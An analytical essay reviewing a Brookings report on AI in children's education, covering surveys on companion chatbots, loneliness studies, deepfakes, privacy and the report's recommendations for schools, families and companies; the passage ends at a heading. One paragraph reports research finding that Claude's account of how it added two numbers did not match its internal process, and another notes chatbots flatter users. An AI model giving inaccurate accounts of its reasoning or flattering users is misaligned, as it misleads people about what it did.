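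Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an article in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health by the psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues, two of them high school students. They worry that AI companions will lead teenagers to expect instant replies and constant approval from friends and partners. This concern is based on developmental theory and on what teenagers told the researchers. Such evidence helps identify what to study but doesn't show how often teenagers develop these expectations, so the headline claims more than the article supports.

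The evidence that chatbots flatter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that flattery makes children unable to take criticism. Researchers could test the second claim by giving some children a flattering chatbot and others a blunter one for a few months, then comparing how the two groups respond when a teacher corrects their work. None of the studies of loneliness and well-being below included a comparison like this.

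### How many children use companions

In CDT's survey, 42% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, and 19% said that they or a friend had used it for a romantic relationship. These numbers are hard to use, like those from CDT's questions about homework, because including friends means that a single user can account for several positive answers. The share of students who had a chatbot romance themselves could be far below 19%, and it can't be calculated from the answers.

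Arizona State University reported that 42% of adolescents had used chatbots "for friendship-related purposes" and 19% for romantic relationships, but these percentages include adolescents who had not done so themselves. People often leave out this qualification.

The wording of survey questions could greatly affect estimates of how many young people use AI for mental health support. In CDT's survey, 42% said that they or a friend had done so. In November 2025, RAND asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about their own use, and nearly one in five had turned to chatbots for mental health advice, according to The Washington Times (2026). Such use was more common among those aged 18 to 21, so the share among school-age children was probably below that overall figure. In a further advisory that November, the American Psychological Association (2025) warned that most of these tools were not designed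 to give treatment.

Asking only about a student's own use doesn't always give a lower number, though. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, and more than half used them regularly. Slides by Robb, who worked on the survey, show that its broad definition included role-playing with characters from a favourite show or game. A teenager who had done this once could count as a companion user, though few people would call that a friendship.

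In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux and eight co-authors avoided the problem of definitions by analysing the keystrokes of 3,363 American children and teenagers whose parents had installed a monitoring app called Aura. They counted one child using one AI app on one day as one case. In 62% of cases, the child used AI as a tool, for homework or information. Friend-like conversation appeared in 6%, romantic role-play in 8% and sexual role-play in 15%. A case could fall into several categories.

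These are shares of days, not of children, and a few heavy users could account for many of those days. The median child used AI apps on only four days, while one used them on 247. Families who pay for a monitoring app are also unusual, and six of Maheux's co-authors work for Aura. Still, this is the most direct evidence of what children do with chatbots. It suggests that companionship is a fairly small part of their use, but that sexual and romantic role-play was relatively more common among the younger users.

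In CDT's survey, 31% of the students who talk to AI for personal reasons do so on school devices or software, so the use of companions on school laptops is probably not purely a matter for parents. This doesn't mean that schools are supplying companions, since students could reach them through an ordinary web browser on a school laptop.

### Less time with people

Prinstein told the Senate that every hour teenagers spend talking to a chatbot is an hour they aren't developing social skills with other people. This is true, but it doesn't show that chatbots reduce time with people, because an hour with a chatbot might replace an hour of television. Displacement does harm only if the chatbot replaces people. Teenagers gave the Arizona State researchers some examples of that, such as asking a chatbot for homework help instead of messaging a classmate, or looking to it for support after an argument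 with a boyfriend or girlfriend.

In the closest study of displacement, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

The links were small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation heavier at the start had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. A more serious weakness is that Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey. They can show that heavy users spent less time with others, but not that this time had fallen. People with few friends may use AI companions more. Another weakness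 is that 63% of participants dropped out, although most of them had left the recruitment platform altogether.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a larger study, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but there was no clear effect in the other direction. The researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory, according to PsyPost. I would not put much weight yet on an effect that appears on one measure of loneliness but not on a broader and more stable one.

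Experiments can separate cause from effect better, but the ones so far have been short. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-year university students. For two weeks, each student either texted another first-year student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

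The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The researchers suggest that people feel less lonely partly because they care for someone else, and a chatbot doesn't need care. They also say that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. It does show that a student who chats with Sam instead of texting a classmate misses a benefit that the classmate would have provided.

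*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either talked to a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive. But three weeks may be too short for an attachment to form, and people assigned to a chatbot may differ from those who seek one out.

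According to Aalto University, researchers compared Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika from the year before and the year after each first mentioned it. Afterwards, the posts were more about relationships, but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who hadn't mentioned Replika. The comparison group strengthens the evidence, but it can't rule out that people turned to Replika just as their lives were getting worse.

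Some findings are favourable. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher well-being, most clearly if they were very lonely. The Reporter for Kids describes a study of more than 10,000 teenagers in which well-being rose over four months among users of a conversational app that psychologists had helped to design. That app was much less human-like than today's companions, so its success is better evidence for narrow use than for companionship. Ha and colleagues also think that AI could help teenagers who have trouble getting support elsewhere, such as disabled, gay or rural teenagers. Teenagers with nobody to talk to may have little human contact for AI to displace.

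The evidence that displacement causes harm is suggestive but weak. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats displacement and dependency as documented in some groups but not yet measured across a population. The year-long studies followed adults, and effects on teenagers could be larger if Prinstein is right about the adolescent brain. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use data from their phones. It should be more informative than anything available today.

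### Whose work is it?

Brookings reports that many teachers doubt the authenticity of students' work, while students increasingly question whether their teachers' materials and feedback are really their own. This loss of trust doesn't depend on anyone feeling attached to a chatbot. If a teacher knows that about five of thirty essays came from a chatbot but can't tell which ones, the 25 students who wrote their own are also under suspicion. Similarly, a student who gets fluent but generic comments can't tell whether the teacher wrote them.

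CDT's survey found that many teachers and students doubt each other's use of AI. In it, 71% of teachers said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was the student's own, and 49% of students thought that teachers who bring AI into class aren't really doing their job. Most people in both groups, 71% of teachers and 64% of students, also thought or feared that AI weakens skills such as writing, reading comprehension and critical thinking. These answers don't measure anyone's skills, but the worry makes suspicion more likely, because a teacher who expects students to be getting weaker will be more surprised by a good essay.

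In the result most relevant to relationships in school, half of students said using AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teacher. Agreement was 56% in the group that reported the most AI use in their classes and 46% to 48% in the groups that reported less. Many students in the lowest-use group reported no use at all, so some of them must have been giving an opinion about AI rather than describing their own classroom. The gap of roughly ten points is therefore a better guide to the possible effect of classroom AI than the overall 50%, though it doesn't prove an effect.

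These answers show that distrust exists, but not that it has grown. Teachers suspected students of copying long before chatbots, and Vilcarino and Langreo quote Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that many of the risks in CDT's report "existed pre-AI", although AI makes some of them worse. Still, I think the mechanism is probably real because it is so simple. Copying from a classmate leaves two matching essays, whereas a chatbot can write a different one for every student.

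### Deepfakes and the correlation with school AI

The subtitle of CDT's report says that schools' embrace of AI is "Connected to Increased Risks to Students". The evidence is a comparison of people who reported many uses of AI at school with those who reported few or none. The most striking gap concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, photos or recordings made with AI. Among students who reported many uses, 61% had heard of a deepfake that showed someone from their school, compared with 16% of those who reported few or none.

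| Answer | Few or no uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had heard of a deepfake involving their school | 16% | 61% |
| Teachers who had heard of one | 13% | 45% |
| Students who said they or a friend had used AI for a romantic relationship | 9% | 32% |
| Teachers who reported a large data breach at their school | 18% | 28% |
| Teachers who said AI gives them more time with students | 33% | 74% |

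Laird and colleagues mostly describe these as correlations. But GovTech quotes Laird as saying that increased use of AI in schools can be seen to "affect real-life relationships", a causal claim that the survey can't support.

The students were reporting whether they had heard of a deepfake, so one incident in a school of 2,000 can produce 2,000 yes answers, or very few if the school deals with it quietly. Students whose teachers talk about AI are also more likely to know what a deepfake is and to recognise one. CDT's figures suggest that awareness can change independently of the number of incidents. The share of parents who had heard of a deepfake at their child's school rose from 17% to 27% in a year, while the share of students fell from 40% to 36%. The fall among students is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI use in schools drives deepfakes, since schools were using more AI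 by then.

Some people are also more inclined than others to answer yes. CDT classed students as reporting many uses if they said yes to at least four of six, so the heavy group would contain more of these people even if every school were identical. They would also be more likely to say yes to questions about deepfakes and chatbot romances. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because heavy users reported more of the benefits too. If the deepfake gap were proof that school AI causes harm, the gap in benefits would also be proof that it gives teachers much more time with their students.

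Schools also differ in other ways. A large school with a laptop for every student may use more AI and also have more students who know how to make a deepfake. Or a school may add lessons about AI in response to a deepfake. A teacher's lesson planner also seems unlikely to lead a student to make a fake picture of a classmate, which the student could do with a phone app. A better study would compare schools' own records of incidents before and after some of the schools adopted AI.

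### Privacy and data breaches

The Brookings report lists privacy under its safety risk, and AI companions make the privacy problem more serious because children tell them sensitive information. Prinstein warns that the data may include a child's medical information and questions about sexuality or mistreatment by others. Prinstein also cites early research suggesting that children are more likely to confide in AI than in adults they trust.

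In CDT's survey, 23% of teachers said their school had suffered a large breach of student data during the year. The higher figure among heavy users of AI has the same weaknesses as the deepfake comparison, and a breach of an attendance database would count even if no AI was involved. Still, each new tool that stores student data adds another place it can be stolen from. Among parents, 69% were worried about the privacy of data their child's school holds, compared with 49% of students and 35% of teachers, even though teachers often choose the tools a class uses.

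## What the report asks of schools and families

Burns and colleagues respond to these risks with a framework of twelve recommendations under three pillars. Prosper is about changing teaching and learning. Prepare is about the knowledge, training, policies and money that schools need to use AI well. Protect is about children's privacy, safety and healthy development.

| Pillar | Recommendation |
|---|---|
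| Prosper | 1. Change what students do in school |
| Prosper | 2. Create educational AI tools together with teachers, students, parents and communities |
| Prosper | 3. Use AI tools that teach instead of telling |
| Prosper | 4. Study how children learn and develop in a world with AI |
| Prepare | 5. Promote AI literacy for students, teachers, parents and education leaders |
| Prepare | 6. Prepare teachers to teach with AI |
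| Prepare | 7. Set out a clear vision of ethical AI use, centred on human agency |
| Prepare | 8. Find new ways to pay for closing the AI divide |
| Protect | 9. Stop designing platforms to hook children, and design them for good mental health |
| Protect | 10. Regulate educational AI |
| Protect | 11. Buy technology that protects students' privacy, safety and security |
| Protect | 12. Help families manage children's AI use at home |

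Numbers 1, 5, 6, 7, 11 and 12 concern schools and families most directly.

On the report's web page, Burns and colleagues urge everyone involved to choose at least one recommendation to advance over the next three years. In their recommendation brief of March 2026, they set no deadline but encourage people to choose "preferably several". A district could meet this modest request without helping any child, for example by choosing recommendation 7, publishing two pages on ethical AI, and leaving its homework unchanged. Burns and colleagues also write that the three pillars "must work in concert", which is hard to reconcile with letting everyone choose just one recommendation.

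### Who should do what

In his review, William Penuel criticised the report's recommendations as well as its evidence. According to the National Education Policy Center, he found little clarity about who should carry out the twelve actions and minimal guidance on how to implement or evaluate them.

A table in the March brief shows which of eight groups lead each recommendation and which support it. The groups are governments, education funders, technology companies, education systems, civil society organisations, families and communities, researchers, and students. Seven of the recommendations have one leading group and five have two.

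The brief's table, which matches recommendations to the groups that should act on them, was probably new in March. The January summary from Brookings lists the groups without matching them to recommendations, and the brief presents the matching as its own contribution. Penuel would also have had less reason to complain if the report had included the table. The brief and the review came out in the same month, so it's unclear whether one influenced the other.

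The table still leaves a lot vague. A single column, "Education systems," covers a national ministry, a district that signs software contracts, and a principal who decides whether teachers get time for training. In the text on recommendation 1, Burns and colleagues give all eight groups a role, which does little to narrow down who is responsible. They note that responsibilities differ between countries, which is a fair reason for broad columns. But the brief doesn't rank the twelve recommendations or estimate what each would cost a school, so Penuel's complaint about how to choose among them still holds.

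### Less work done only to be handed in

In Recommendation 1, the most ambitious of those for schools, Burns and colleagues call for less "transactional task completion" and more work whose purpose students can see, such as mapping the plants in a local park for a community project. They think that many of the harms to learning come from adding a powerful technology to a kind of schooling that has hardly changed since the late nineteenth century. One secondary student described it as "memorize, recite, forget". If students see an assignment only as something to hand in, a chatbot that finishes it in ten seconds seems to do everything they need.

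The diagnosis is plausible, but most schools haven't adopted the remedy. Educators have advocated more meaningful schoolwork for decades or even centuries, as the authors acknowledge. AI gives schools a new reason to change, but it doesn't make classes smaller or remove the tests that reward recall. Three years would be very fast for a change of this kind.

Individual teachers can act much sooner on one part of the recommendation, the call for teaching that is "AI-aware, AI-assisted, and, when necessary, AI-resistant". In AI-assisted teaching, students use AI for a purpose such as getting feedback or seeing a writing technique. AI-resistant teaching relies on discussion, work with classmates and the student's own voice. AI-aware teaching, which the brief doesn't define, presumably means planning tasks on the assumption that students have a chatbot at home.

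Suppose a teacher of fifteen-year-olds usually sets an 800-word essay, due in a week, on whether the voting age should be 16. A chatbot can write the whole essay, and the teacher may not be able to tell.

To make the assignment AI-aware, the teacher could give the question to a chatbot and see which arguments come back. The teacher might then ask students to use points from Tuesday's class discussion and an interview with an adult they know. Students would hand in their notes and spend three minutes answering questions about the essay. They could still use AI if they explained how they used it. These requirements make copying harder, though a determined student could invent the interview, and questioning 30 students for three minutes each takes an hour and a half.

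In an AI-assisted version, students would write a first draft in class without AI. A chatbot would then argue against each student's position, using a prompt from the teacher, and the student would revise the essay to answer the two strongest objections. The teacher would read the conversation along with the essay. This would give every student an opponent, which one teacher can't do alone. But it would work only if students engaged with the objections, and the students in the Tennessee trial mostly ignored their AI tutor. A general chatbot would also write the revision if a student asked.

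In an AI-resistant version, students would put their screens away, debate the question in pairs, switch sides halfway through, and then write the essay by hand before the lesson ends. This is the best protection against cognitive offloading, but it uses lesson time that the homework version didn't, and a student with dyslexia who normally relies on assistive software would need an exception.

The best version depends on what the lesson is for. If students are learning to build an argument, they should probably do that part without AI, though a chatbot's objections could be useful once they have an argument to defend. Burns and colleagues list drafting and generating ideas among the tasks AI can support. This is surprising given their worry about offloading, since finding ideas and drafting make up most of the thinking in a school essay. But they add that AI can't support writing and critical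 thinking unless the teaching of these skills improves first.

The brief also suggests that students audit their own use of AI, recording when it helped them work through something difficult and when it did the thinking for them. School leaders could then use the results to set policy. This would cost little, but students are not always good judges of their own learning. In the Turkish experiment, those who practised with a chatbot overestimated how much they had learned, so schools would benefit from also giving a short test without AI.

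### Attention and phones

Some of recommendation 1 would be good advice even without chatbots. Burns and colleagues want schools to strengthen the abilities that make learning possible, such as self-control, working memory and the ability to switch between points of view. Young children can practise by listening without interrupting while a classmate reads and then asking a question, and older students can practise by switching sides in a debate.

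The report also supports limits on phones in school, including all-day bans, so that students talk to each other at meals and during breaks. It makes an exception for phone use that a teacher has approved, because a school without a science laboratory or computers may have no other way to show students a simulation or teach them about AI.

In the CDT survey by Laird and colleagues, 59% of American teachers said their school had banned phones during the school day, though 52% of parents were concerned about such bans. A phone ban may help students pay attention, but it has a limited effect on their use of AI because they can open a chatbot on a school laptop.

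### AI literacy, mostly off screen

AI literacy means knowing how AI works, what it can and cannot do, and how to use and judge it. Burns and colleagues want schools to teach it in every subject instead of leaving it to computer science. They say this need not require much screen time. A history teacher, for instance, could hand out a printed chatbot answer about the French Revolution that contains an invented quotation, and have the class check it against the textbook. Younger children would start with games and other offline activities, and older ones would gradually try the tools themselves.

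Countries have organised AI education differently. China requires at least eight hours a year from the age of six, which is less than 15 minutes in a typical school week. Singapore includes the uses and risks of AI in several school subjects. India made AI a separate subject for grades 9 to 12, and the AI Samarth initiative there teaches parents as well as students and teachers.

Teaching AI literacy in every subject helps students learn to check AI where they use it, since catching a false date takes different knowledge from catching a wrong step in algebra. However, each department may assume another is covering the basics. A school could avoid this by assigning topics to specific subjects, for example bias in data to mathematics and invented sources to history.

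The authors also suggest that trained students lead short sessions for their classmates on how to check AI's answers, when not to use AI, and when to ask a person instead. Students may well listen to each other more readily than to a teacher. But a sixteen-year-old who is good with chatbots may not recognize bad advice from them, so these sessions can only supplement a teacher's lessons.

### Training teachers before the tools arrive

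Recommendation 6 covers both trainee and working teachers. Trainees would learn the theory, practise using AI in lessons, and study how it can both support and harm learning. AVID Open Access notes that teacher-training courses take time to catch up and don't help people who already teach. For working teachers, Burns and colleagues want training that starts before a school adopts AI, continues during adoption, and brings together teachers of the same subject and grade.

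The report also recommends that teacher training on technology strengthen teachers' knowledge of their own subjects, which such training can easily overlook. A chemistry teacher who is unsure about reaction rates, for example, can't tell whether an AI worksheet on them is right. The report also suggests having students try a draft activity before the lesson and say how tempting it would be to let AI do all the work. Students probably know the shortcuts better than the person running the training.

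Laird and colleagues found that 85% of American teachers had used AI and 48% had received any training from their school or district on its policies for using AI in class. At least 37% had therefore used AI without such training. The survey didn't measure how long the training lasted, so the 48% could include teachers who attended one short briefing.

Likewise, 48% of students had received some information about AI from someone at school, but this included information on personal use. Only 366 of the 1,030 students, about 36%, had received any information about using AI for schoolwork. Most people who had training or information found it helpful, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they taught or studied differently afterwards.

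The topics were mostly the simpler ones:

| Topic covered | All teachers | All students |
|---|---|---|
| How to use AI tools effectively | 29% | 16% |
| What AI is and how it works | 25% | 12% |
| General risks, such as bias and errors | 22% | 17% |
| When students may use AI on assignments | not asked | 22% |
| What to do when a tool goes wrong | 14% | 14% |
| How to respond if AI use is harming a student | 11% | not asked |

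The 11% is the most worrying figure, given the report's concern about AI companions. Fewer than one in four of the teachers who had training learned what to do if a student's use of AI seemed to be causing harm. If a student stops sitting with friends at lunch and tells a teacher that only a chatbot understands them, the teacher needs to know whom to tell and what to say to the student. This is probably one of the easier gaps to close, because schools can add AI to their existing procedures for students in distress.

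Teachers might not ask for this training. The three topics they most wanted were how to use AI effectively, how to detect AI-written work, and how to respond to suspected cheating. Students and parents, unlike teachers, both put general risks in their top three. If a district asked only its teachers what to cover, the course would probably focus on using AI and dealing with cheating.

### A written policy

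In recommendation 7, Burns and colleagues ask schools to adopt a policy that encourages students to use AI to explore and learn, without handing their thinking over to it. They cite guidance from Washington State, under which good use starts with a person's own question and ends with their own reflection and edits. A student writing the voting-age essay would work out a position first, perhaps test it with a chatbot, and then make the final changes alone.

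This principle is helpful, but it makes a weak rule. A student could type in the teacher's question, change a few words of the answer, and argue that the work had begun and ended with a human. Many teenagers already rewrite AI's answers to sound like themselves. A policy needs examples for particular assignments, so that students know which uses of AI are allowed.

Burns and colleagues also cite studies showing that teachers and students are more likely to use AI where a school has a policy. They don't discuss the difficulty that more use may mean wider use. Causation may also run the other way, since schools where many people use AI have more reason to write a policy.

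Students also have to know the policy. In CDT's survey, only 22% of students had received information on when they could use AI on assignments, and 17% on the punishment for breaking the rules. Parents and students both named the rules on assignments among the three things they most wanted to hear about. A teacher can put the rule for each assignment on the assignment sheet at no cost and without waiting for a district's vision statement.

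### Buying software and checking what is already there

Recommendation 11 is about using schools' buying power. The brief advises schools to buy only products that meet criteria like these:

- the strictest privacy settings are on by default
- the product collects only the data it needs to work
- the company explains how it stores, shares and deletes data
- the school keeps ownership of the data and can have it deleted
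- chatbots have safety features, such as alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress

A large district can insist on such terms because companies want its business, but a district with two schools may have to accept the standard contract unless it joins with others or relies on an outside certificate. The brief lists several certificates and checklists that could help. One checklist comes from Imagine Learning, which sells digital courses to schools, so a cautious buyer would compare it with another.

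Most of these purchasing criteria concern data and safety, and a product could meet all of them but teach students little. In the CDT survey, 23% of teachers reported that an AI system at their school had failed to work as described, treated students unfairly or damaged the community's trust in the school. Some of the checklists in the brief, including one from the National Education Association, also cover evidence of effectiveness. Schools should give effectiveness as much weight as privacy, and ask for results on tests that students took without AI.

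Burns and colleagues also recommend that education systems audit every technology vendor and digital tool they use, to find out what student data each one collects and who can see it. They call this a "no regret" action because it would be useful however AI develops. For example, a district that had done the audit could respond faster to a data breach.

The argument for an audit is strong, but even a "no regret" step takes staff time. If a district had 200 tools and each took two hours to check, one person would need ten working weeks. The district would also have to repeat some of the work, because products change after it buys them. Companies sometimes add AI to tools teachers already use. This makes an audit more necessary, because a school can't write sensible rules for AI it doesn't know it has.

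### Where districts have started

Districts have started in different ways. New York City and Los Angeles chose year-long moratoriums on students' use of AI. The district that Winthrop described in September 2026 audited screen time and teaching approaches. Hillsborough County, Florida, adopted a policy before it had a guide to implementing it.

The moratoriums go further than anything the Brookings report recommends, since its framework allows students to use AI in narrow ways. A pause could still help with recommendation 6 by giving a district a year to train teachers before students start using the tools. If the district did little in that year, it would face the same problems afterward.

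Hillsborough's order has a different weakness. A board can adopt a policy in one meeting, but teachers then have to interpret it for each assignment, and two teachers in the same school may interpret it differently. Starting with an audit seems the best of the three for most districts, because it shows what students are doing before anyone decides what to change and doesn't take away a useful tool in the meantime.

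### What families can do

In Recommendation 12, Burns and colleagues suggest that students hold a forum every three months to explain to parents which AI tools the school uses, where the data goes, and how to opt out of sharing it where possible. Schools would also send the basic facts home. Parents could get safety advice from people they already know, such as paediatricians, sports coaches and religious leaders.

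Better information for parents is overdue. Laird and colleagues found that 89% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity, but only 50% of parents said their child's school did. If so many parents don't know about long-established monitoring, they are unlikely to know which chatbot came with this year's reading program. Only 15% to 21% of parents had received information on each of the three AI topics that parents most wanted to hear about, including how the school would protect students' privacy.

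The brief advises families to agree on a plan for limiting screen time, including time with AI, and to talk about what it displaces, such as sleep, exercise and seeing friends. It also advises parents to review what their children do online and to set an example with their own devices. Parents who ask a chatbot every question will have trouble persuading their children to think first.

The report also recommends that parents explain why an AI companion isn't a friend in the way a person is. A parent could ask when the companion last needed help, or last had a bad day that wasn't made up. Friends need things from each other, which may be part of why texting a fellow student eased loneliness in the trial with first-year students. Asking such questions will probably go better than announcing that the friendship is fake, especially with a teenager who already feels that nobody listens.

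This advice is sensible, but the brief cites no study showing that such conversations or plans change how children use AI. Reviewing a teenager's chats could also backfire, because a sixteen-year-old who expects a parent to read them may switch to another account and be less willing to ask for help when something goes wrong. For older children, an agreement about when and why a parent would look seems more likely to last than regular inspection.

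Families also differ in how much they can do. In CDT's survey, 62% of parents with household incomes of $50,000 or less had used AI, compared with 82% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Parents who have never used a chatbot can still set a bedtime for devices, but they will find it harder to tell a homework tutor from a companion. In the lower-income group, 58% said their child had used AI, compared with 81% in the higher-income group. Some of that gap may exist because parents who haven't used AI are less aware of their children's use.

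Many parents want more control than recommendation 12 would give them. In CDT's survey, 72% of parents and 43% of teachers agreed that a teacher who wants to use AI in class should first give parents the chance to opt their child out. The opt-out that Burns and colleagues mention covers only data sharing. Far fewer parents might actually opt their children out, since some may support the right without planning to use it.

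Teachers have practical reasons to hesitate about letting students opt out. If three students in a class of 30 opt out of an AI-assisted essay, the teacher has to find another way for them to hear objections to their essays, perhaps by pairing them with classmates. That is manageable for one essay but much harder for a mathematics program that students use every day. A school could reduce the problem by planning a version of each major assignment without AI, which it would also need when the software fails. It should also tell parents what opting out would involve, because a parent worried about AI companions might have no objection to a spelling tool.

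Opting a child out of classroom tools would not affect the chatbot on the child's own phone. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that many companies with products for students "outsource a large share of the responsibility" for children's safety to busy families. The report's own advice adds to that work, since someone in the family has to read the safety guides, agree on a screen-time plan and check the conversations. A parent who works evenings may manage very little of this, and their child may spend the most time alone with a chatbot.

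## What the report asks of technology companies

In recommendations 2, 3 and 9, Burns and colleagues ask technology companies to design educational tools together with teachers, students and parents, to make tools that teach students instead of telling them the answers, and to stop judging products by how long children spend on them.

### Teach, not tell

A general chatbot usually gives a complete answer to a question. Burns and colleagues think this makes many students passive, but they treat it as a design choice that companies can change. They suggest four alternatives and illustrate one, explainable AI, with the sum 15 + 27. The table applies all four to that sum.

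| Design | How it works | A possible reply to a child |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic design | the tool disagrees with the student | "You wrote 32, but 15 + 20 is already 35. What happened?" |
| Progressive disclosure | help comes in small steps | "Start with the ones. What is 5 + 7?" |
| Explainable AI | the tool shows its reasoning | "I added 20 to 15 to get 35, then added 7 to get 42." |
| Cognitive forcing function | the student has to think before help arrives | "Write down your own answer first." |

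A child who wants to learn can follow the two steps in the explainable version and see why it helps to split 27 into 20 and 7. But that version still includes the answer, so a child who just wants to finish can copy the last number without doing any addition.

Burns and colleagues value explanations partly because they build "calibrated trust", which means relying on AI when it deserves trust and doubting it otherwise. That is a good aim, but a chatbot's explanation doesn't always describe how it reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59, and found that one part estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached the answer, its reply described the textbook method of carrying the 1. A child can still learn to add from that explanation, but it is weaker evidence about whether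 to trust the model than it appears.

Whether progressive disclosure makes students do the work depends on how they get to the next step. If a student has to type 12 before the tool goes on, the student is doing the addition. But Burns and colleagues also allow the tool to reveal more whenever the student asks, so the student could get the answer, 42, by clicking a "next hint" button a few times.

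Antagonistic design works only when the student has already given an answer or opinion to challenge. It works for a child who has written 32 after forgetting to carry the 1, but not for one who has only typed in the question. GBH describes the purpose as pushing back against preconceived notions, and an eight-year-old adding two numbers has few of those. The design is much better suited to a student defending an opinion in an essay. In arithmetic it could even do harm, because a child who correctly writes 42 may change the answer when challenged.

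A cognitive forcing function comes closest to making the student do the work. Burns and colleagues give the example of a writing tutor that asks students to name three things to improve in their essay before it comments. But a child can type any number to get past the question. A stricter tool could require a serious attempt, but that would penalize a child who is really stuck.

The designs would probably work best in sequence. The tool could prompt the child to try the problem, give small hints if the answer is wrong, and show the full reasoning only at the end, when the child has an answer to compare it with.

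### Do the four designs work?

The sources for these designs vary a lot in strength. For progressive disclosure, Burns and colleagues cite UXPin, a company that sells design software. For antagonistic design, they cite a 2024 paper by Cai and colleagues, which draws on a workshop where participants invented imaginary AI tools rather than on a test of a real one. The brief presents these designs alongside cognitive forcing, which was tested in an experiment, but doesn't compare the evidence, a small example of what Penuel complained about.

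In that experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the AI's advice with an explanation, while others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them think first. Those with the forcing designs were less likely to follow bad advice than those given explanations, as the example of 15 + 27 would suggest.

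However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. That is awkward for schools, because Winthrop worries most about students who are looking for a shortcut. The experiment measured decisions, not whether participants had learned anything they could use later without the AI.

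Later research leaves much of that question open. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing and examines trust, overreliance and "perceived critical thinking". But people can feel they have thought critically without becoming better writers.

The trials with students give mixed support. In the Turkish experiment, hints prevented the harm but didn't raise exam scores. Fischer and colleagues came closer to testing whether students should think first, and found that students who had to read alone first learned less. Reading a text isn't the same as attempting a problem, so this doesn't refute cognitive forcing, but it is a reason not to assume that every delay helps.

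Students can also avoid a tool that slows them down, as most did with Khanmigo in Tennessee. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) identifies a related problem for developers, which is that interactions in benchmark tests of AI tutors differ from those in real use. A tutor that gives excellent hints to a simulated student who answers every question may be no use to a real student who types "idk".

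There is therefore a fairly good case for withholding answers to prevent harm, and a much weaker one for doing so to raise achievement. A company with a million students on its mathematics tutor could find out more at fairly low cost by assigning the four designs at random for a term and then having schools test the students on paper.

### Building tools with the people who use them

Recommendation 2 asks companies to involve teachers, students and families in designing a product, when they can still change what it does. One teacher told the Brookings researchers that "AI is being done to us, not with us". An engineer who works on educational AI called companies' usual consultations with these groups "superficial".

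The best example in the brief is the Netherlands' National Education Lab AI (NOLAI), at Radboud University. The Dutch government is funding it from 2022 to 2032. Teachers, school leaders, researchers and companies develop the research questions together, build prototypes, try them in schools and evaluate them. People from education, academia and business share control through a steering group, and the lab passes its findings on to schools and companies.

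Suppose some primary teachers can't tell which children have misunderstood fractions until they mark the end-of-term test. A company working alone might build them a fractions chatbot. If the teachers helped choose the problem, they might explain that they need a list, before Thursday's lesson, of who is stuck on what. The children might not have to talk to an AI. Because the lab has public money for ten years, it can drop a prototype that doesn't work, which is harder for a start-up that has promised its investors a product.

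Burns and colleagues describe how NOLAI works but give no results for its tools, so the arrangement is promising but not yet proven. NOLAI also has little influence over the general chatbots that most children use, since their makers didn't design them for Dutch classrooms and don't need the lab's approval.

Students could take part at lower cost through the student AI councils the brief suggests, whose members would try products before a school buys them and work with developers in short design sessions. Winthrop told Vilcarino that young people could probably come up with great ideas for AI that serves their needs, and that they should understand that generative AI "is not the laws of physics" but something people made. Students could also help find faults. For example, a ten-year-old would probably discover within minutes that the cognitive forcing question accepts any number.

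Co-design can also start outside the companies. Ghana NLP, a group that works on language technology, found that systems such as Google Translate handled most African languages badly or left them out. It adapted BERT, a Google language model, to work with Twi, a major Ghanaian language. The group could do this only because Google had released the model openly and let others modify it.

The brief's American example is less convincing. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic pledged $23 million to the American Federation of Teachers, a union, to open the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City. The academy offers free training to teachers and school staff, and union leaders help run it. Teachers are also supposed to tell the companies how to develop AI for students. But the academy mainly trains people to use existing tools, so it fits better under recommendation 6.

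The academy's funding also raises a problem that Burns and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the brief. After describing Google's $1 billion commitment to AI education, training and research, they warn that such partnerships must not be "simply marketing and customer capture strategies". The academy reduces this risk by covering several companies' tools, but all three funders still gain if teachers leave the course more inclined to use AI, whichever product they choose. Evidence that the course teaches when to leave AI out of a lesson, or that any of the companies has changed a product because teachers there objected to it, would help show that the academy is more than marketing.

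### The case against rewarding time on screen

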